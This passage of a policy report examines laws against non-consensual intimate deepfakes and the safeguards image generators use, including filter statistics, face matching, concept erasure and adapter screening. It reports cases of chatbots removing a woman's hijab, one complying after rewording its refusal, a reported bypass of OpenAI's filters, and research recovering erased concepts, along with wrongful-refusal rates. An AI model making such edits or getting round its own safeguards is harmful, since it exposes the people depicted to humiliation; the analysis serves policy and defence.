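The Act calls a fabricated intimate image a "digital forgery" and defines it as one that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic image. This is narrower than the EU's test, which requires only that the face, voice or body be realistic. A photorealistic nude of a minister riding a dragon might fall outside the American law because nobody would think the whole scene was real. A publisher could also argue that a large "AI-generated" label makes a fake distinguishable. Courts should reject that argument if the picture under the label is convincing, since a label does little to reduce the humiliation.

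If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it, and that the picture is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the forgery shows a minor, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher intended to humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone sexually. The Act exempts good-faith reports to the police and legitimate medical, scientific or educational uses.

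The public-concern condition may help the Act survive a constitutional challenge, because American courts give more protection to speech on public matters than on purely private ones. A judge struck down California's law on election deepfakes, which restricted speech about candidates, the kind of speech that courts protect most strongly.

England and Wales have had a similar offense since January 2024, covering both real and fabricated images. For the basic offense, prosecutors do not have to prove that the person who shared the image meant to cause harm.

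### Removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, the American Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), this duty applies broadly to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. In May, it announced a website where people can report platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one (FTC (2026)). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. It also advises platforms to give each request a number and keep victims informed. The agency sent warning letters to companies, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and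 Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026). No penalty appears to have followed by early December.

The main objection to the Take It Down Act is that platforms will remove lawful pictures. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the removal system may cover more content than the criminal offense does. For example, someone could request the removal of a news photo of public concern that is lawful to publish.

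The penalties encourage platforms to remove reported images without checking the requests closely. A platform that wrongly leaves ten reported images online could owe $530,880, if each counts as one violation, but the Act protects it from liability for removing lawful images in good faith. Unlike American copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the picture no procedure for objecting and sets no penalty for a false request.

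These are good reasons to add an appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests, but not to abandon the deadline. A platform can restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake, but it can't delete the copies people made of an intimate image while a moderator was deciding.

Britain introduced its own 48-hour removal duty on 29 June 2026, through the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The duty covers search engines as well as platforms. It also applies to copies that the company identifies as "substantially the same", so companies should also remove cropped versions. A company may leave the content up if it considers that the picture is not an unlawfully shared intimate image, or that the report does not come from the person depicted or their representative. The American Act has no equally explicit exception. But the British Act gives a fast complaints procedure only to people who report images,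 not to people whose posts are removed.

Both removal duties apply to images, not to the files used to generate them. A site that hosts an adapter trained on pictures of an actress must remove a reported nude image from the adapter's page, but neither duty requires it to delete the adapter.

### Making an image or asking for one

In England and Wales, it is a crime to intentionally create an intimate image of another adult without their consent, or to ask for such an image, even if nobody is shown the image. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created these two offenses, which took effect on 6 February 2026. Neither applies to someone who reasonably believed that the other adult consented, and both allow a defense of reasonable excuse.

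The picture must look like a photo or film of the person and show them in an "intimate state", which includes nudity, sexual acts, wearing only underwear and using the toilet. The *Sexual Offences Act 2003* excludes things of a kind "ordinarily seen in public", so a picture of a woman in a bikini on a beach is probably lawful, while one of her in underwear is probably not. The EU's ban covers neither picture.

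The British law also deals better with face swaps than the EU ban does. Both exempt edits that reveal nothing new, such as brightening an existing nude. But the British exemption applies only when someone modifies a photo or film of the same person and adds nobody else. Putting a colleague's face on a performer in a pornographic film fails both conditions.

Under the British law, a person can give general consent that covers later pictures, whereas the EU requires consent for each one. When a court decides whether a user reasonably believed he had consent, it considers any steps he took to find out. Ticking a box to confirm consent would show that he knew consent mattered, but not that he had asked the person depicted.

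A request is an offense even if nobody fulfills it, wherever the recipient is. The offense covers open requests to anyone, so it would apply to a bounty like those on Civitai for a sexual image of a real woman. It also covers agreeing to someone else's offer to make the image and asking for a particular detail to appear in it.

The law is less clear about prompts to a private chatbot. If the chatbot makes the picture, the user probably counts as having created it. If a filter blocks the prompt, prosecutors would have to argue that the user made a request to a "person", which might include the company but not its software. They can't easily charge him with attempting to create the image, because English law generally doesn't criminalize attempts at offenses that only magistrates try. A public post that tags Grok doesn't raise this problem, because other people can read the request.

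The maximum sentence is currently six months in prison. Prosecutors have up to three years from the offense to bring a case, if they act within six months of receiving enough evidence. The three-year limit matters because a victim may discover a private picture long after someone made it. A court can also take away the computer that contains the picture. Parliament has approved separate orders requiring offenders to delete intimate images, but these were not yet in force in August 2026.

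Punishing private creation is open to serious objections. A picture that nobody else sees can't damage a reputation, and finding it may require the police to search someone's private files. A person may also lawfully imagine a colleague naked or draw her from memory. But a realistic file differs from a thought because a thief, a later partner or the maker in an angry moment can release it, and the person depicted can't control that risk. Limiting the offense to realistic images, with a low maximum sentence, seems a reasonable compromise.

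US federal law does not generally make it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult and keep it. Some states go further. Texas, for example, punishes both producing a sexually explicit deepfake without consent and distributing it.

The DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill, would let the person depicted in an intimate forgery sue for at least $150,000. It covers anyone who shares the forgery, or who makes or possesses it with intent to share it. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, leaving it to the House to approve. If Congress has not passed it by the end of the current term on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it becomes law, a victim would have little chance of winning against someone who clearly meant to keep the image private.

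### Supplying the tool

Britain's offense of supplying nudification tools took effect on 29 June 2026. It came from a government amendment to the crime bill. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) describes the amendment as a response to a proposal by Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords. The two ministers also repeated a plan to make creating and requesting intimate images "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act. Platforms must take active measures against such offenses without waiting for complaints.

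The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* prohibits making, adapting, supplying or offering a "thing" for use as a generator of intimate images. Whether a thing is "for use" in this way depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances, so a misleading label would not protect an undressing app.

In the British offense, the word "thing" includes programs, services and information in electronic form, so it covers an adapter file. EU law is less clear about weights that someone distributes without a working program. The British offense also doesn't require commercial activity, so it can apply to a hobbyist who uploads an adapter for undressing people.

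The maximum sentence is three years, six times the maximum for making a picture. Company directors can be personally guilty if they agreed to the offense or knowingly allowed it. The supplier has a defense if it proves it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. A service for adult performers could rely on this defense if it matched every customer's face to the photos. But the word "all" sets a high standard, and a court could ask why a company that filtered prompts did not also check the finished pictures.

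A separate exemption covers a site that stores a user's file if the site didn't know what the file was and promptly removed it or blocked access after finding out. In 2025 Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of openly labeled sexual adapters, and the company removed only some of them. If that happened today, the company could lose the exemption for the files it left up. The exemption may also not cover Spaces, because Hugging Face runs those tools as well as storing them.

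Parliament also approved a stricter offense for image generators optimized to produce child sexual abuse images. It covers mere possession of the generator and carries a maximum sentence of five years (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*). According to the UK government's factsheet on the Act, offenders train models on abuse images or on one child's likeness and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models of 128 named victims. The government says the offense will not criminalize AI developers because it targets people who optimize models for this purpose.

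This offense had not come into force by August 2026. Britain's ban on supplying tools that generate nude images had taken effect, but it covers only tools for images that appear to show adults. Making or possessing the images of children was already a crime, and prosecutors may be able to charge a supplier with encouraging or assisting that crime.

A safety team that gets a model to produce an abuse image during a test has made an illegal image. The same Act now lets ministers write regulations that give authorized testers a defense and attach conditions to each authorization. The power covers tests for intimate images of adults as well as abuse images of children. It took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defense under it until ministers make the regulations and authorize particular testers. No such regulations appear to have been published.

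American states have also begun to target tools. Minnesota passed a law banning nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, condemns both the apps and Grok but thinks xAI has a good case, calling the law badly drafted and "ridiculously overbroad". American courts can strike down a law that prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech along with harmful speech. A ban would therefore be safest from challenge if it covered only realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people who did not consent, which is close to what the EU chose.

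A 2025 California law, AB 621, also lets people depicted in deepfake pornography sue a business that continues to serve a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what the site does. This gives payment companies and web hosts a legal reason to withdraw service, as Civitai's card processor did on its own.

### Using a likeness at all

Many American states have a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their identity, such as advertisements. Tennessee expanded its version with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, in force since July 2024. Legislators were mainly concerned about AI imitations of singers, but the Act protects every individual.

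The ELVIS Act also lets a person sue anyone who makes available software or another technology whose primary purpose or function is to produce that person's likeness or voice, if the supplier knows that the person did not authorize this. An adapter made to depict one actress meets that description even if nobody uses it for sexual pictures, but a general image generator doesn't, because it can draw anything. Of the laws in force in these countries, this one comes closest to regulating the thousands of these adapters that Civitai hosted.

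The Act exempts protected speech, including news, criticism, satire and parody. These exemptions fit a comedian's finished sketch better than they fit the adapter used to make it.

A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a similar right nationwide, letting people control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness, with exceptions for news and satire. It would also cover products designed mainly to replicate specific people without permission. Its sponsors reintroduced it in the Senate in April 2025 (Music Business Worldwide, *As AI deepfakes spread, Denmark plans to give individual citizens copyright ownership*). Like the DEFIANCE Act, it will lapse in January if Congress has not passed it.

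English law has no general right over one's own image. In 2015 the singer Rihanna won a case against the shop chain Topshop for selling a T-shirt with her photo on it, but only because buyers might have thought she had approved the shirt. A person whom shoppers wouldn't recognize couldn't use that argument, but might have a claim for libel, harassment or misuse of personal data, depending on the picture.

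Denmark has proposed a much broader law. In the summer of 2025, its culture ministry announced an agreement among parties holding more than 80% of the seats in parliament, according to Irish Legal News' *Denmark responds to deepfake era with copyright protection for faces and voices*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes two protections in the resulting draft. One requires consent to share realistic digital imitations of anyone's personal characteristics, including appearance and voice. The other requires consent to share imitations of performers.

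The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025, unofficial translation) would extend the general protection to foreign nationals. An American actor could therefore use the protection against a fake shared in Denmark. It would last until 50 years after the person's death, so it would also settle whether families can object to videos of the recently dead.

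The Danish draft was supposed to become law on 31 March 2026. It was still a draft on 1 June, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), which notes that the Commission had sent comments in February. There appear to be no reports of its adoption since then.

The Danish right would cover many of the non-sexual pictures that the EU ban leaves out. The person depicted would have to prove only that someone shared a realistic imitation of her without permission, not that the picture damaged her reputation.

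Such a broad right needs a strong exception for satire. The Danish draft exempts caricature, parody and criticism of society or people in power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. A realistic picture of a minister asleep in parliament could be either satire or misinformation, depending on whether viewers realize it is a joke. A platform that has to decide quickly may remove it to be safe. The exception would work better if platforms had to let the satirist reply before removing non-sexual pictures of politicians.

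In *Copyright or personality rights*, Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) question whether this protection belongs in copyright law. An owner can normally sell a copyright, while a personality right normally stays with the person. If people could sell the right to their own face, a young model might sign it away in a first contract and later be unable to stop pictures she hates. But platforms already have staff and procedures for copyright complaints. Denmark could keep those procedures while making the right impossible to sell.

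### One colleague and two pictures

Suppose a man uploads 12 photos of a colleague to a service that trains adapters, and ticks a box falsely stating that she agreed. He posts the adapter on a model-sharing site under her name. He then uses the training service's generator to make a realistic picture of her lying drunk under her desk, and then one of her naked. He doesn't show the pictures to anyone.

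The table shows his position at each step, including two he might take later. The Danish column shows his position if the draft becomes law.

| What the man does | United States | England and Wales | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the adapter | No federal offense | An offense only if the circumstances show that it is for intimate images | Not covered |
| Posts the adapter | She could sue in Tennessee | The same as for training | Probably not covered |
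| Makes the drunk picture | No federal offense | No specific offense | Not covered |
| Makes the nude picture | No federal offense, but a crime in some states | A crime | Not covered |
| Later shares the drunk picture | She could sue in Tennessee | Possibly libel or harassment | She could object |
| Later shares the nude picture | A federal crime if he intends or causes harm | A crime | She could object |

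In England, a man who trains an adapter on a woman's likeness could be liable before he generates anything, depending on what he plans to make. If he wrote to a friend that he was training it to make nudes of her, a reasonable person could conclude that he was adapting a tool for that use. He would then risk three years in prison for the adapter, compared with six months for a nude picture. If he only wanted a picture of her drunk, training the adapter would probably not be an offense.

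Denmark's draft law would give her no claim as long as he keeps both pictures private. The EU directive that requires countries to criminalize publishing sexual deepfakes does not bind Denmark, which has opted out of EU criminal law. Other Danish laws might still apply to him, especially if he used the pictures to threaten her.

The training service could face liability at a different time. In Tennessee, it could be liable for supplying him with a file whose only real function is to reproduce her. Its best defense is that it relied on the box he ticked and so didn't know she had refused. That defense would end once she complained, and the service would be in a much weaker position if it then trained another adapter of her for him.

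The British tool offense would probably not apply to the service if its filters are effective and a single nude image got past them. It might apply if the generator routinely undresses people on request, because a reasonable person could then conclude that the company supplies it for that use. In Denmark, the EU ban would already apply to the company if its safeguards were inadequate and others could reproduce the result. British and Danish data protection law also applies to how the company handles her photos, whether or not anyone shares a picture.

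The site hosting the adapter faces the least legal risk. Neither 48-hour duty applies, because he posted a file, not an intimate image. She could sue the site in Tennessee after telling it that she never agreed, but the site might invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from most liability for users' content. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, and American appeals courts disagree on whether that exception covers state publicity rights.

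In England, the site must act once it knows that a file is a generator of intimate images. An adapter that makes ordinary portraits may not qualify, even though anyone could combine it with a sexual adapter. The Danish draft would cover any realistic sample portraits on the adapter's page, but probably not the adapter itself. The person depicted could therefore have the portraits removed while the adapter remained available for download.

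## ChatGPT's image generator: layers of detection and refusal

The EU ban and the British offense of supplying a tool both depend partly on what a company did to prevent intimate images. OpenAI's system cards, documents that describe a new model's risks and safeguards, include some evidence of how well its measures work.

The first card for ChatGPT's built-in image generator appeared in March 2025 with GPT-4o. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang described the accompanying policy as a shift from "blanket refusals" toward preventing real-world harm. That policy needs filters that can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 followed in April and September 2026, and the 2026 figures below describe those two versions. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for Images 2.6, which came out on 4 November.

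### From the request to the finished picture

If a man uploaded a photo of a colleague and asked ChatGPT to show her in transparent underwear, the chat model in the 2025 design would receive the request first. OpenAI had trained that model to refuse some requests without calling the image generator. A chat model can also explain its refusal or suggest something else.

If the chat model passed the request on, a second layer checked the prompt. In Images 2.0, this layer used classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "sexual" or "allowed". Images 2.5 uses language models instead. Both can catch a sexual request that contains no explicit words, which a list of banned words would miss.

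The third layer checks the uploaded photo. In 2025, OpenAI compared every upload with known child sexual abuse images and used a classifier to estimate whether a realistic photo showed a child. At launch, the company did not allow any edits to realistic photos of children. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an additional check that analyzes the photo and the prompt together and is meant to find malicious edits.

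A separate model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. If the colleague's photo and the request both looked harmless, this check is the last chance to block the picture. The fifth layer monitors accounts for repeated misuse across requests.

None of the layers in these cards involves asking the colleague, so a false scene that the rules allow would get through, as it would with Sora's filters.

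### Harmful images and wrongful refusals in 2025

For GPT-4o, OpenAI reported how often the system produced images that broke OpenAI's rules and how often it refused requests the rules allowed. OpenAI tested the prompt and output filters by themselves, and then together with the chat model's refusals.

| Test set | Unsafe images, filters only | Unsafe images, with chat refusals | Wrongful refusals, filters only | Wrongful refusals, with chat refusals |
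|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of conversations by human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Thousands of synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Text prompts reflecting real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Erotic content, 364 examples by human testers | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Erotic content, 927 synthetic examples | 1.0% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |

On the human testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals prevented about a third of the unsafe images that the filters had missed, but more than doubled the number of wrongful refusals. For intimate images, the extra refusals seem worth it, because a user who is wrongly refused only misses out on a picture.

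The high rates of wrongful refusal come from tests designed to probe the boundaries of the rules. On a set of real-world prompts, which were closer to ordinary use, the rate was 0.7%. At that rate, a service that received a billion requests a week that its rules allow would wrongly refuse seven million of them. The real-world set contained only text prompts, so it doesn't show how often the system refused innocent edits to family photos.

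OpenAI tested its child classifier on a set that included 1,113 realistic images of children. The classifier recognized 97% of them, or about 1,080. But only 80% of the images it labeled as realistic children belonged in that group, so it must have labeled about 1,350 images that way, roughly 270 of them wrongly. OpenAI had tuned it to treat ambiguous cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit their own portraits. That tuning was sensible for a new system, but a way for adults to prove their age would have reduced the number wrongly blocked.

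### What a second filter adds

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how two filters work together. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce prohibited images, turned off blocking for the test, and generated 3,112 images. A grading model classified 685 of them as violations. OpenAI then checked which of those 685 each filter would have caught.

The image filter caught 598 images (87.3%) and the prompt filter caught 529 (77.2%). Together they caught 658 (96.1%), because the prompt filter caught 60 that the image filter missed. Both filters missed the other 27.

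The image filter missed 87 of the 685 images and the prompt filter missed 156. If their mistakes were independent, both would have missed about 20 of the same images (87 × 156 ÷ 685). The actual number was somewhat higher, which suggests that the same cases tend to be difficult for both. Adding more filters of the same kind would therefore help less than you would expect from multiplying their error rates.

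Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode that reasons about the request before drawing. OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, and 6.7% of its test images were violations, compared with 22% in the standard mode. The filters caught 87.5% of those violations, a smaller share than in the standard mode, so in both modes a little under 1% of all test images were violations that neither filter caught.

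These results depend on the grading model's accuracy. If it labeled a harmful image harmless, that image would count as safe even if the filters had also missed it.

### One image or four

In the September card, OpenAI reported that 1.09% of its adversarial prompts led to a prohibited image with Sunburst, the larger version of Images 2.5, and 1.41% with Flare, the other version. For sexual content, the rates were 0.52% and 1.04%, down from 2.07% with Images 2.0.

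Sunburst's apparent fourfold improvement over the older model comes from a small sample, and OpenAI notes that none of the improvements in this measure was statistically significant. All the published percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts. If that was the size, Sunburst showed one prohibited image, Flare two and the older model four. One failure in 193 attempts is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%.

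The same table shows that the system handles hateful and sexual prompts differently. When a prompt asked for hateful content, Sunburst produced a harmless picture instead in 88% of cases. It did so for only 10% of sexual prompts, and the system blocked 89%, so protection against sexual images depends heavily on the filters.

Neither of the two 2026 cards gives a rate of wrongful refusals, so a generator that refused every request would get a perfect score in both. The cards also give no separate figure for intimate images of real people or for edits of uploaded photos, so they don't show how often ChatGPT undresses a person in an uploaded photo. The September card groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire and several other things in a category called "Other", where 1.64% of Sunburst's results were prohibited images.

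Outside tests are hard to compare with these. *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results in 52% of cases on T2ISafety, a public benchmark, and that the model rewrites some prompts to make the picture safer. The model did worst on violent and disturbing content, so the low score doesn't show that it often produced intimate images.

### Repeated attempts and account monitoring

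A filter that misses 1% of harmful requests may still fail against someone who keeps trying. A person who made 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one prohibited image (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance may be lower if the filter refuses the same request every time, or higher if the user learns from each refusal. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) reports a bypass of OpenAI's safeguards that put real people in sexualized positions, and findings from October 2026 show that users could still bypass filters on recent OpenAI and Google models.

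Account monitoring can detect patterns across requests that a check on a single request would miss. For example, twenty refused edits of the same woman's photo in one evening are strong evidence of intent, even if each request was ambiguous.

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a series of penalties for users who look for child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT shows a warning and a source of help, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. After repeated violations, OpenAI can close the account or report the user to the authorities. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 specifically describe suspending accounts only for biological misuse. OpenAI could apply the same penalties to people who repeatedly try to undress someone in an image, and a pause would also limit the harm to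 users flagged by mistake.

OpenAI released a new classifier for child abuse images at the same time. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so reviewers would look at far fewer innocent family photos. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the detailed published test results, because platforms had relied on a few tools whose makers disclosed very little. Developers should publish the same kind of results for tools that detect intimate images of adults.

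### A hijab and a dress

A filter can work as intended and still allow a serious violation, because people decide what it looks for. On 1 October 2026 the Guardian published a test of what four chatbots allow and refuse.

Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, had posted an altered photo of a real Muslim woman on X. The original showed her crossing a street in a hijab and a long dress. In Odoul's version, her hair and arms were bare, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). Nobody established what software made the edit.

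Guardian reporter Johana Bhuiyan gave the chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did. Gemini first refused, saying it could not alter a person's appearance without consent, but it showed the woman's hair when asked to make her look more "western". Claude, which doesn't edit images, said it would not make such a change even if it could.

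SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit in the same test. When Bhuiyan then asked ChatGPT and Grok to remove a woman's dress, both refused. ChatGPT said that removing a dress exposes the body, while removing a hijab changes a head covering. Later in the conversation, it acknowledged that uncovering someone's hair can be "a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice".

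This was a handful of requests, and a chatbot's stated reasons may not describe what its filters did. The woman was also invented, so a system that could tell might have treated her differently from a real person. But the pattern across several head coverings, compared with the refused dress, is good evidence that these systems treat exposed skin as the boundary. The EU ban sets a similar boundary by listing body parts.

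Australian law takes account of what the person depicted chooses to cover. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, an image can count as intimate if it shows someone without religious or cultural clothing that they always wear in public. The Act also requires a setting in which the person would expect privacy, so a fake image set on a street, like the one Odoul posted, might not qualify.

A generator can't determine that from one photo, but it doesn't have to. It could refuse to remove any head covering or clothing from a photo of someone else without that person's consent. This rule would wrongly block some people who only want to remove a friend's baseball cap. An exception for hats would fix most of those cases, and a woman who no longer wears a hijab could use a liveness check to edit her own old photos.

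Gemini's first answer gave the right principle, but a differently worded request still led to the same edit. Comparing the original photo with the finished picture could have caught this.

### From a name to a face

Rules for particular people, such as the opt-out for public figures, require the system to recognize those people. The simplest method is to search the prompt for names on a list and their common variants. If the service finds one, it refuses the request or applies stricter rules.

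Names are easy to check, and a name filter works well when the model can draw someone only because the prompt names them. But many people can share a name, such as "David Mayer". In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write that name, and OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. A name filter also doesn't work when a user uploads a photo and refers to the person in it only as "this woman".

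A service can instead compare faces. Software finds the face in the photo and straightens it, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses 512 numbers and trains the network so that photos of the same person give embeddings that point in nearly the same direction, even if the lighting or expression differs.

The software then measures how closely two embeddings, a and b, agree in direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

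similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. A similarity of 1 means the lists point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

For example, if each embedding had only two numbers, a protected actress might have (0.6, 0.8) and two uploaded faces might have (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). All three have length 1. The first upload scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 against the actress, and the second scores 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. If the service counts any score above 0.5 as a match, it treats the first upload as the actress and the second as someone else.

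The service chooses that cutoff, or threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more photos in which the actress is older, turned away from the camera or wearing glasses. A service can also run the same comparison on the finished picture, which catches a famous face that the model reproduced from its training data.

### One percent of innocent uploads

Suppose a service keeps a collection of embeddings, called a gallery, for 10,000 protected people and sets its threshold to give a false match rate of one in a million. As in the Civitai example, the risk grows with the size of the gallery, because the face of someone who isn't in it has 10,000 chances of a false match.

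The probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%, so about 10,000 of every million innocent uploads would match someone.

Most matches could then be wrong. Suppose that 1,000 of every million uploads show a protected person and the system recognizes 95% of them. It would produce 950 correct matches and about 9,940 false ones, so fewer than one match in eleven would be correct. If a tenth of the 4 billion images that OpenAI's users make each week involved an uploaded face, the same settings would produce about 4 million false matches a week.

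The service could lower the false match rate to one in 100 million, cutting false matches to about 100 per million uploads, but it would also miss more real ones. It could also compare faces only when identity would change the decision. If 2% of requests put a person in a scene that might defame them, and the service matched faces only for those, it would wrongly match about 200 people per million uploads instead of 10,000. When it finds a match, the service could offer a cartoon or ask for proof of consent instead of refusing.

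The calculation assumes that every pair of different people is equally likely to match, which isn't true even for strangers. In a study for the US standards agency NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and that many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces more often than white ones. At ten times the average rate, a person would falsely match someone in this gallery about 10% of the time. A service that reported only its average rate would conceal a serious inconvenience for some users.

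A gallery also has the gap that Civitai's moderators faced, because it can include actors and politicians, whose photos are public, but not a student whose classmate wants to make fake nude images of her.

Private people could register their faces. In October 2025, YouTube began a voluntary scheme that let some creators submit an identity document and a selfie video so that it could look for AI copies of their faces. This makes sense for people who earn a living from their face. Extending it to everyone would bring more false matches and a more sensitive database, and people can't change their faces after a leak as they can a password.

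### The law on scanning faces

Two privacy laws make a gallery difficult even if it works. The first is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. It requires a company to tell a person in writing why it needs a scan of their face geometry and for how long, and to get a written release, before obtaining the scan. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind.

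Actors who register could sign a release, but the service also has to scan everyone in the uploaded photos to find out whether any of them is in the gallery, and a user can't sign a release for a friend. A service that negligently scanned a million Illinois residents without releases would risk $1 billion in liability.

American courts have disagreed about whether people can sue over face data collected by a service they never used. In *Monroy v. Shutterfly* (2017), a federal judge let a man sue a photo service after someone else uploaded his picture. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim because Facebook's numerical "face signatures" of non-users could not identify them. A service that deletes every embedding that doesn't match could rely on *Zellmer*. Its argument would be weaker for embeddings that do match, since their purpose is to identify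 people. Illinois's own courts also don't have to follow the decision.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter in principle. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. An ordinary photo is not biometric data in this sense, but it becomes so when software turns the face into an embedding for identification.

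The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, considered almost the same arrangement in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. In its example, a hotel uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but the hotel must scan every guest to find them, so the system is unlawful unless the other guests agree too. An image generator that scanned every upload for registered actors would have the same problem.

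Article 9 also has an exception for substantial public interest, but it needs a basis in EU or national law. Legislators could pass a law to protect people from intimate images, with a duty to delete unmatched embeddings immediately. But they would have to justify scanning millions of innocent people's faces, which is hard when a service can require proof of consent before undressing anyone and doesn't need a gallery of faces to do so.

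### Taking a person or nudity out of the model

None of these filters apply when a user runs a downloadable model at home, so developers have also tried to remove the model's ability to draw certain things. One method is to leave certain pictures out of the training data. Another, which takes less computation, is to modify an existing model.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, do this with the model's own predictions. Let ε(x) be the model's prediction of the noise in a picture x with no prompt, and ε(x, c) its prediction when the prompt names a concept c, such as nudity or a particular actress. The difference between the two is the direction in which the concept pulls the picture. They train a new copy of the model to predict the following whenever the prompt contains c:

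ε(x) − η × [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

The number η sets the strength. If one value in the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, and η is 1, the new target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The copy therefore learns to move away from the concept when someone asks for it. Training needs no pictures of the concept, which is an advantage if the pictures would be intimate or illegal.

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of removal to 100 concepts at once, including celebrities' faces. That is only a hundredth of the gallery in the earlier example, and a developer also has to check that removing one actor doesn't damage pictures of others.

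Removing individuals does nothing for private people, because the model never learned their faces. Removing nudity is more useful because it applies to any face, although it also affects medical illustration and art.

Concept erasure often removes less than it appears to. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) showed in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* that supposedly deleted concepts could be recovered after every erasure method they examined. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between erasure that stops a prompt from leading the model to the concept and erasure that makes the model less able to produce the concept at all. Testing a model only with the forbidden word doesn't show which of the two has happened.

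*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) showed that a concept removed from a model can return unintentionally when a developer later trains the model on seemingly unrelated pictures. Removal is even harder to maintain when a user adds a sexual adapter, because the user is trying to restore what the developer took out. Concept removal therefore can't replace checks on the files that people add later.

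### Screening an adapter before publishing it

ChatGPT does not accept users' adapters, so OpenAI avoids this problem. A site that hosts adapters could check each one in two ways before publishing it.

One test, mentioned in the section on Civitai, uses neutral prompts. The host could generate 20 pictures of people, turn the faces into embeddings and compare all 190 pairs. If nearly all the pairs match, the adapter almost certainly reproduces one face. The host should repeat the test without the adapter, because some base models tend to draw similar faces anyway. The host can also run a nudity detector on the first 20 pictures.

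The test takes little computing time. At four seconds a picture, 20 pictures take 80 seconds, so testing the roughly 218,000 adapters on Civitai in January 2025 would have taken about 200 days on one processor, or 20 days on ten. The test can miss an adapter that responds only to a particular word, so the host should require uploaders to state any such word and should remove files whose descriptions prove false.

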